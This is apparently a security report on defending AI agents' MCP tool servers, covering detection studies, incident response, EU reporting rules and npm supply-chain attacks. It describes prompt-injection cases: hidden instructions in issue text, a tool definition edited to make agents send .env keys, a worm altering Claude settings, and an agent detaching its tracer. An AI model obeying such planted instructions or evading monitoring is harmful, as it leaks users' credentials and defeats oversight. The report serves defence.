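Doubao-1.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 would raise about 15 times as many false alarms. At five minutes each, dismissing GPT-5's false alarms would take 23 hours. Real logs would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless logs in the test were designed to resemble attacks. Both models are also more than a year old.

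Newer models also have trouble detecting malicious tools. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid malicious code in the tools of 139 real servers without changing the tools' definitions or results. Given the tools' inputs and outputs, which contained no sign of the attacks, GPT-5.2 caught almost none of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found many attacks when given the network traffic, but they also flagged 28.4 and 26.5 per cent of the harmless tools, respectively. A team with 40 harmless tools would get about 11 false alarms from either model.

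Yuan and colleagues trained a much smaller model on such traffic. It detected nearly all the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of harmless tools. However, most of the attacks were of types it had seen in training. All of them also ran on every call, and an attacker who waits a month before stealing anything would be harder to catch.

The kind of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded each of 4,047 agent sessions both as a transcript with the agent's tool definitions and as a trace of system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or connect to the network.

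When a tool quietly copied credentials through a log, ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.586 on the first record and 0.976 on the system calls. When the attack came through text that the agent retrieved, they averaged 0.906 on the first record and 0.703 on the system calls. A team that monitors only one of the two will be noticeably worse at detecting some kinds of attack.

Standard tools also need adapting. King and colleagues tried the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, and got an AUROC of about 0.57. Their own method doesn't yet cover agents embedded in code editors or desktop applications, where many developers use them. A malicious agent could also try to detach the program that traces its system calls. The trace would record the attempt, but the detectors don't yet use that information.

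Small changes to a tool's inputs are especially hard to detect. In one test run, a detector that Zavrak trained on full text caught only 21 of 57 attacks that changed only those inputs. These four studies compare software with other software, so they don't show whether a human analyst would do better. On this evidence, a team should use exact rules for alerts and use a model to suggest other sessions for a person to review.

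### Known flaws and unknown servers

The NSA recommends a formal process for tracking MCP vulnerabilities through public databases, vendor advisories and open-source issue trackers. It also suggests adding each server's patch history and known problems to the inventory. Pinning makes tracking more important because a pinned server keeps its flaws until somebody updates it.

Reviewing vulnerability advisories takes longer as more are published, even though most concern software the team doesn't use. At a minute each, 200 advisories a day would take more than three hours to read, and 400 would take most of a working day. A script can discard nearly all of them if the team keeps an inventory of the exact versions it uses, including dependencies. The team can then start with flaws that attackers already exploit and servers that hold valuable credentials.

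Tracking can't help with servers that nobody has listed. To find those, the NSA suggests scanning the network regularly and comparing each scan with the last because servers can change ports.

However, a network scan will miss many local servers. The host often starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it directly, so the server doesn't listen on the network. If `repo-server` ran this way, a scan wouldn't find it on any laptop. The team also has to search configuration files on each machine and check outgoing traffic for remote servers that other companies run.

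Finding a server does not establish whether it is safe. Ramparts, one of the scanners that the NSA names, flagged none of the servers in which Yuan and colleagues had hidden malicious code.

### Responding to a compromised server

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance and replaced a 2012 version. NIST (2025) emphasises that all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) play a part in incident response. An invented incident shows why the earlier functions belong in a response plan.

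At 9:10 on Monday 18 January 2027, a developer reads an advisory about `repo-server` 2.3.1. Attackers had taken over the publisher's account before that version came out. Their code sometimes adds instructions to the issue text it returns, and it also tries to send private files to an outside address. The team had approved this version on 1 December, 48 days earlier.

**Finding every installation.** The audit log shows calls from nine laptops and a build machine. A search of configuration files finds the server on the tenth laptop, whose owner has never used it. The team has a complete list of installations by 9:30. Without an inventory or logs, the team would have to ask in its group chat, and the replies would leave out the build machine.

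**Disabling the server.** The team removes `repo-server` from the allow list and stops its container on every machine. Deleting only the configuration entry might leave a running copy connected. The team keeps the stopped containers and the package because they may be the only evidence of what ran.

**Revoking credentials.** By 10:00 the team has revoked the server's tokens at the code host that issued them. The team had stopped the server first because a developer might otherwise have seen it fail and given it a new token. Disconnecting the server would not have been enough, since the NSA notes that the core MCP specification doesn't require a process for revoking tokens. The team also replaces the passwords and keys stored in the two repositories the server could read. If the team didn't know which tokens the server held, it would have to revoke every token its developers use.

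**Reconstructing the calls.** The audit log contains the 4,300 calls that agents made to the server, in 410 tasks, but a malicious server can also use its token without being called. The code host's access log shows that the build machine fetched 212 files at 3:00 on 9 January, when no agent was running. The filtering proxy's log shows that the proxy then blocked the server from sending data to an unknown address. Without these two logs, the team would have to assume that attackers have everything the token could read.

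To check what the agents changed, the team downloads the issues again through a trusted program, puts the text in the same format and compares the hashes with those in the log. Thirty-one don't match. People have edited 28 of those issues since the calls, which leaves three unexplained.

After one of the three calls, the agent added an unfamiliar package to the team's product, and a colleague merged the change on 14 January. The stored text of the result contains the hidden instruction. With only the hash, the team would have known just that something was different. The team removes the package, rebuilds the product on a clean machine and checks whether any release contained it. Without trace identifiers, it would have to review every change any agent made in 48 days.

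The team can use the log and the 212 file names to identify and notify the customers whose information the server read. It can tell them what happened and that it has found no sign of data leaving through the blocked route. It shouldn't promise that no data left, because the agents could also send data out through other calls, which the team is still checking. Without logs, the team could only send every customer a vague warning.

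**Deciding on restoration.** Two days later, the publisher releases version 2.3.3. The team treats it as a new server, with a full review and new tokens, and asks the publisher how the attackers got in. Someone other than the server's owner decides whether to restore it. If the publisher can't explain the break-in, the team should do without the server, even if the new code looks clean.

### Reporting duties

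Whether a team that used a compromised server has a duty to report it depends on what the team sells, whose data it holds and what the incident affected.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires them from 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report after that. An incident can count as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, so the merged package in the example might trigger the duty, particularly if the team had shipped it.

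Organisations have a separate duty to report breaches of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that processes data for its customers has to tell them about a breach without undue delay. Contracts may set shorter deadlines.

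The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao reports that, after a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. An agent that fixes ordinary bugs probably isn't a high-risk system. The EU may revise its other digital laws too, so a team should confirm the current deadlines before an incident, while it still has time to ask a lawyer.

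### Measures of maturity

A team can measure its readiness through short drills:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Time to list all users of a server | Choose a server without warning, then check the list against the actual machines |
| Time to revoke a server's credentials | Revoke them all and confirm that a test call fails |
| Completeness of the audit log | Take 50 agent actions from the code host's log and look for them in the audit log |
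| Detection rate | Count how many deliberately triggered events raised an alert |
| Quality of alerts | Count how many of last month's alerts led to any action |

For a ten-person team, an hour is a reasonable target for each of the first two measures. The result should count only if the list is correct. Otherwise, a team that reads out an old spreadsheet in two minutes will beat one that searches every laptop.

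Even if all 50 actions in the completeness test appear in the audit log, the log could be missing up to about 6 per cent of actions overall. The sample needs to include actions from the build machine and the host's built-in functions, where gaps are most likely.

At least one drill a year should take place while the server's owner is away, to check that somebody else can find the inventory and revoke the tokens.

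## Comparison with software supply chain security

Pinning, inventories and incident drills all come from older practice. Software teams have long built on packages that strangers wrote, and package registries have spent about a decade developing protections against the risks of doing so. Kraishan considers the main protections, including signing, provenance attestation and automated malware review, largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. A local tool server is usually a package itself, so a team can apply many package controls to it unchanged, but several of those controls don't work when the server is remote.

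### What each control guarantees

A lockfile with hashes guarantees that every machine installs the same files, but not that the files are harmless. If a team pins a malicious version, every install from that lockfile will include it.

Signing identifies who released a file. Developers can lose long-lived signing keys or have them stolen, so Sigstore, an open-source project, issues certificates that expire within minutes. Each certificate links a signature to an account or automated workflow and is recorded in a public log.

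A provenance attestation records the source and build process behind a file. The in-toto project provides a format for such signed statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard they are to forge. Build level 1 requires only a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep its signing keys away from the builds it runs.

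A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. When a flaw in a library becomes public, a team with SBOMs can quickly find which of its products contain that library. Vulnerability databases record which versions of a library have known flaws. Registries such as npm also remove malicious packages, which prevents new installations but leaves existing copies in place.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) recommends four groups of practices for software producers: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured releases and responding to vulnerabilities. A customer can ask whether a producer follows the SSDF, but can't confirm the answer by inspecting a package.

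| Control | Guarantee for a package | Counterpart for a tool server | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile and hashes | Every machine installs the same files | The same for a local server; a hash of the tool definitions for a remote one | Any check on a remote server's code |
| Signing | A known account or workflow released the file | The same for a local server; a registry name tied to a GitHub account or domain | A signature on a remote server's tool definitions |
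| Provenance attestation | A known process built the file from known source | The same for a local server | Evidence of which code a remote server is running |
| SBOM | A list of the components | The same for a local server | A widely used format for listing what each tool can do |
| Vulnerability database | Known flaws for each version | The same for a local server | A version that a remote server's user can verify; entries for dangerous combinations |
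| Malware removal | No new installations | Removal from the MCP registry | A warning to users who are already connected |
| SSDF | The producer follows sound practices | The same for a server's publisher | Rules for the team that connects the server to an agent |

### What registries, hosts and catalogues offer now

The official MCP Registry has some of npm's basic controls. It ties server names to verified accounts or domains. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a user named Alice publishes under `io.github.alice/`. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers* requires a version for every entry, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a published version's metadata as fixed. Teams therefore get a stable record of what the publisher declared. For a remote server, though, that record is mainly an address, and the program running there can change while the record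 stays the same.

The registry also requires a SHA-256 hash for MCPB bundles, a format that packs a local server into a single file. Model Context Protocol leaves it to the host to compare this hash with the file before installation, which is sensible because the host downloads the file. The comparison would detect a file swapped after publication, but not one supplied by an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account and could also provide a matching hash.

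GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in the registry's ownership check for container images. If the service hosting an image refused a request because it had received too many, the registry accepted the entry without checking who owned the image. For every other package type, it treated a failed request as an error.

Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". It is less clear how publishers can withdraw a server. The registry's FAQ states that they can't delete one, but a February 2026 change, visible in a copy of the code on GitCode, lets them mark a version or a whole server as deprecated or deleted, so the FAQ may be out of date.

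Removals from the Model Context Protocol registry also take time to reach users. Host applications are meant to use marketplaces that copy the registry's data, perhaps once an hour, rather than query the registry directly. A malicious entry could therefore stay visible for an hour after its removal, or much longer in a marketplace that copies new entries but ignores deletions.

Some host applications let a company restrict the choice of servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes how a company can connect Visual Studio Code to its own registry and decide whether developers are limited to the servers listed there or only encouraged to use them. GitHub suggests forking the official registry's code as one way to host such a list. The registry's maintainers say their code isn't designed for this and they can't support it, so a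 small company may prefer a managed service.

Commercial catalogues fill some of the remaining gaps. Docker ties local servers to a source commit and labels how far it trusts each publisher. ToolHive, the product described in Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, runs each server in a container with few permissions and can check who signed it. PolicyLayer keeps the history that the official registry lacks, including which tools a server has added or removed, and checks for new npm versions every ten minutes. These descriptions come from the vendors themselves, and each catalogue helps only with the servers it covers. On ClawHub, the registry for agent skills, signing was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues described the registry's checks.

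### Where the comparison breaks down

Hashes, signatures, provenance and SBOMs all depend on having a file. To check provenance, a team computes the hash of the package it downloaded and looks for the same hash in the signed statement. A remote server gives its users no file to hash. Its operator could publish valid provenance for version 3.1, and customers still couldn't tell whether version 3.1 was answering their calls. The same is true of every online service, including the payment and mapping services that ordinary programs have called for years.

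A remote tool server is riskier than those services because a change to its documentation can take effect without a programmer. When a payment company rewrites its API description, its customers' programs work as before until somebody reads the new text and changes the code. But a model reads a rewritten tool definition the next time the host loads it, and may behave differently at once. Comparing hashes would reveal the edit, but automated tests may all still pass, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will find none because the edit is plain English.

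Teams securing packages also benefit from knowing which code runs. If a library has a flaw in its image-resizing function but an application never calls that function, an analysis of the application's source code can often show this, and the team can safely postpone the update. This kind of analysis doesn't work for tools, because the model chooses the calls. A team has to assume that an agent may call any enabled tool, at any point and with any text the agent has read.

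Packages and tool servers both put credentials at risk, but to different degrees. A malicious package has to find credentials before it can steal them, whereas a team gives a tool server a working token during normal setup. An attacker can misuse that token through prompt injection even if the server is not malicious.

Finally, two servers that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Packages sometimes have this problem too, as when an attacker sends a Java application data that makes harmless classes from several libraries run in a harmful order. But such attacks usually depend on a specific mistake in the application, which its developers can fix. With tool servers, the team wants the agent to move data from one tool to another, so there is often no mistake to fix.

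### One harmful sentence, released in two ways

An invented example shows why these differences matter. A publisher offers `search-server` as an npm package and as a remote server, and both forward searches to the publisher's search service. At 9:00 one Monday, a thief who has taken over all the publisher's accounts adds an instruction to the definition of the `search_code` tool. The instruction is to include the contents of the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep keys, with every search. The keys then go to the search service, which the thief controls.

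| Who could notice | New package version | Edited remote definition |
|---|---|---|
| npm or a security company | From 9:00, by comparing the new file with the old one | Only with an account on the server, and only if the server sends it the edited text |
| Users of the official MCP registry | They may see a new version number | They see no change |
| The team's reviewer | Before installation, if the team pins versions | After the edit, unless the host blocks changed definitions |
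| The host application | When it first starts the new version, if it compares definitions | When it next loads the definitions, if it compares them |
| An investigator a month later | From the published file or a copy of it | Only from logs that include the definitions |

A team that has pinned a package is protected from changes to it and can decide later whether to update. A team using a remote server can't delay updates this way, so its only protection is a host that compares each tool definition with the approved one before giving it to the model.

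The package also gets more scrutiny, because npm gives everyone the same file for a given version. Suppose one in 200 teams would notice the new sentence. If 600 teams receive it, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one notices and can warn the rest. But a remote server lets the thief send the edited text to just five chosen customers and the normal text to everyone else, including any researchers. The chance that somebody notices then falls to about 2.5 per cent. At noon the thief can restore the old definition, leaving nothing for an outsider to find.

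The package's advantage is smaller if its code downloads the tool definitions from the internet, because the published file then does not contain the text that the model reads. This is a reason for a reviewer to reject a local server that does this.

One advantage of the remote server is that an honest operator that regains control of its accounts can correct the definition for every customer at once. A package publisher has to persuade each user to update, and some won't hear about the problem for weeks.

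### How well package controls have worked

Package security, which this comparison has so far treated as the mature model, had a bad record in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, stealing developers' credentials and using them to infect more packages. In November a new version appeared, and another worm published 44,000 malicious packages. The 2026 attacks are more instructive because some got past the newest controls.

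On 11 May 2026, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of libraries for web applications. All 84 carried valid SLSA provenance. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* lists the weaknesses that the attackers combined:

1. One of the project's automated workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with too many privileges.
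2. The attackers used it to plant files in a cache that the project's trusted workflows also used.
3. When a trusted workflow ran, the planted code read a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory.
4. npm accepted the malicious versions because the token was genuine.

The attackers never changed the publishing workflow. The attestations correctly named TanStack's own release process, but that process had used the attackers' files. Harness, a software delivery company, explains that in a later attack, provenance identified the workflow that built the packages, but the failure had happened before the build.

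TanStack also responded more slowly than its technology would suggest. According to devtake's summary of the project's own account, TanStack had no internal alerts and learned of the compromise from someone else. The malicious files stayed available for hours because npm's rules prevented the project from withdrawing versions that other packages depended on.

The attack was part of a campaign against npm and the Python registry PyPI that had been active since 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. In July, Microsoft (2026) found that packages from the AsyncAPI project had also been compromised.

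The largest attack of the year began on 4 August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of `keyv`, a widely used storage library. They added malicious files directly to the main branch and immediately published a release, so the malicious versions had valid provenance. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. The worm spread this quickly because it needed no human help. With each stolen publishing token, it downloaded the latest release of every package the token could publish, inserted itself, raised the version number and published the result.

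The reports differ on some of the numbers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counts over 1,300 versions two days later, perhaps because of a narrower definition. The two billion monthly installs measure how popular the packages were. That is about 2.8 million an hour, many of which would have used an older version because of a lockfile or a cached copy.

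Provenance would still have helped with much of ChainDrop. Microsoft found that many of the malicious versions had no matching commit, pull request or tag in the project's source, because the worm had published them directly. A team that accepted only releases with an attestation linked to the public source would probably have rejected those versions, but it would have accepted the first `keyv` release.

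Malware scanning and removal have gaps too. In September, Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reported that npm's malware scanning had missed four new releases containing a worm payload that researchers had already documented. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) says that security advisories didn't cover all of them, so a team that looked them up in a database might have found nothing.

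One of the more promising defences is simply to wait. Microsoft recommends a setting in npm called `min-release-age`, which ignores versions younger than a chosen age. The benefit of a seven-day wait depends on how quickly somebody finds the malware:

| Attack | Time until a public warning | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ChainDrop | Hours | Yes, provided npm removed the versions within the week |
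| `postmark-mcp` | About eight days | No, by about a day |
| Oldest of the eight packages | Possibly about three years | No |

Waiting also delays security fixes by a week, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. Waiting works only for packages, because a team can't stay on last week's version of a remote server unless the operator offers it.

These controls protect only the teams that use them. Kraishan's scan flagged 2.96 per cent of tool servers for an unpinned dependency, but the scanner searches only for dependencies with no version limit. It would probably pass a range such as `^1.4.0`, which allows npm to install any later release below 2.0.0. Most of the remaining servers may therefore have only loosely pinned dependencies in their manifests. Users often don't pin the servers themselves either, and a quarter of public MCP setups have unpinned packages.

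Some of the most popular packages now have provenance attestations, as the TanStack and `keyv` attacks showed. It is harder to find out whether the teams that install them check these attestations, because a check inside a company leaves no public trace. The same goes for SBOMs. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM that covers at least a product's direct dependencies. Until then, many producers can choose whether to make one.

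Package security meets the evidence requirement of a mature process better than it meets the others. Every release has a version and a file that anyone can examine, so Likhith could publish a list of infected packages on the day ChainDrop began. Package security is much worse at keeping malware out. Tool servers would be much more secure if they reached the same standard, but they would still have serious incidents.

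### Old controls, new ones, or both

The reported incidents can be used to argue that tool servers mainly need the existing controls. A check on the publisher would have exposed `postmark-mcp`. Provenance would have made the copied Oura server look suspicious, because its release archive contained a file that wasn't in the source. The flaws at Asana and Mittwald were failures of ordinary secure development, which the SSDF covers. Even the planted instruction file led only to an attempt to install a package that researchers already knew was malicious. The most common weakness in Kraishan's census, a server that accepts connections from anyone, is also an old one.

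At least one tool server's publisher applies these controls thoroughly. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a local server that helps agents search code. Its developers sign every release with Sigstore, attach SLSA provenance and withhold the release if any of more than 70 antivirus engines raises an alert. They also run eight automated audits on every change. One records every network connection the running server attempts and allows only connections to the local machine, DNS and GitHub's release service. Another sends the server 23 malicious messages to see whether it crashes or hangs.

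Codebase-Memory is an easy case, however, because it is a single program file that runs locally and has little need for credentials. None of the eight audits checks the tool definitions for instructions to the model. If an attacker added the sentence about the `.env` file, the signature, provenance and antivirus checks could all still pass.

The scan results from ClawHub also support the case for new checks. SkillSpector missed most of the skills that the registry classed as malicious, but it flagged 75 per cent of those classed as suspicious. A registry that relied on antivirus engines could miss many of the suspicious skills. However, SkillSpector may agree with the registry on these skills only because the language model that assigned the verdicts uses similar criteria.

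Many controls proposed as new are old ones applied to something else. Kraishan wants the registry to keep versions of tool definitions, publish the differences between them, and require fresh consent when a remote server moves to another host. Until then, a host application could record the server's address and package hash at the first connection and warn if either changes, though this wouldn't help if the server was malicious from the start. Madatha applies hashes, lockfiles, audit logs and SBOMs to agents' configuration files, which would help a company find all the copies of a bad instruction. So far, Madatha has tested only whether each mechanism catches deliberately introduced violations, not whether developers would put up with it.

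Majeed and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the lack of anything like a package manager for tool servers. Each host lists its servers differently, so even a simple control such as a lockfile would need a separate version for each host. A shared format would help and would not require any new security theory.

Versioning does not prevent harm from a combination of approved tools or from a stranger's text in an issue. In those cases, every file and definition matches its record, and the damage comes from data moving to the wrong place. Package security offers little help because it controls what a team installs, not where data goes afterwards. Other branches of computer security have studied how to restrict the flow of information between programs since the 1970s, but their methods are hard to apply to a model, which can summarise or reword a secret so thoroughly that no comparison of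 text would find it.

Existing controls should therefore come first, especially for local servers. They take little effort, they work against the kinds of attack criminals have carried out, and without them there is no fixed version to examine. But a team that already pins its servers, checks their publishers and limits their tokens would gain little from a second malware scanner. Its next few hours would be better spent comparing tool definitions at every connection and limiting what an agent can send out after it has read text from strangers. Known incidents offer less support for this second step than for the first, but teams are also least likely to detect attacks through approved tools.

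The same people should manage software supply chain controls and agent tool controls, because attackers already combine the two kinds of attack. The ChainDrop worm can use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to a project's settings for Claude and Visual Studio Code. A team that removes the infected package but doesn't check those settings could be infected again the next time somebody opens the project. The worm sometimes also installs a program that watches a stolen token and runs destructive code when somebody revokes it, so teams need to remove whatever the worm left behind before they revoke any credentials.
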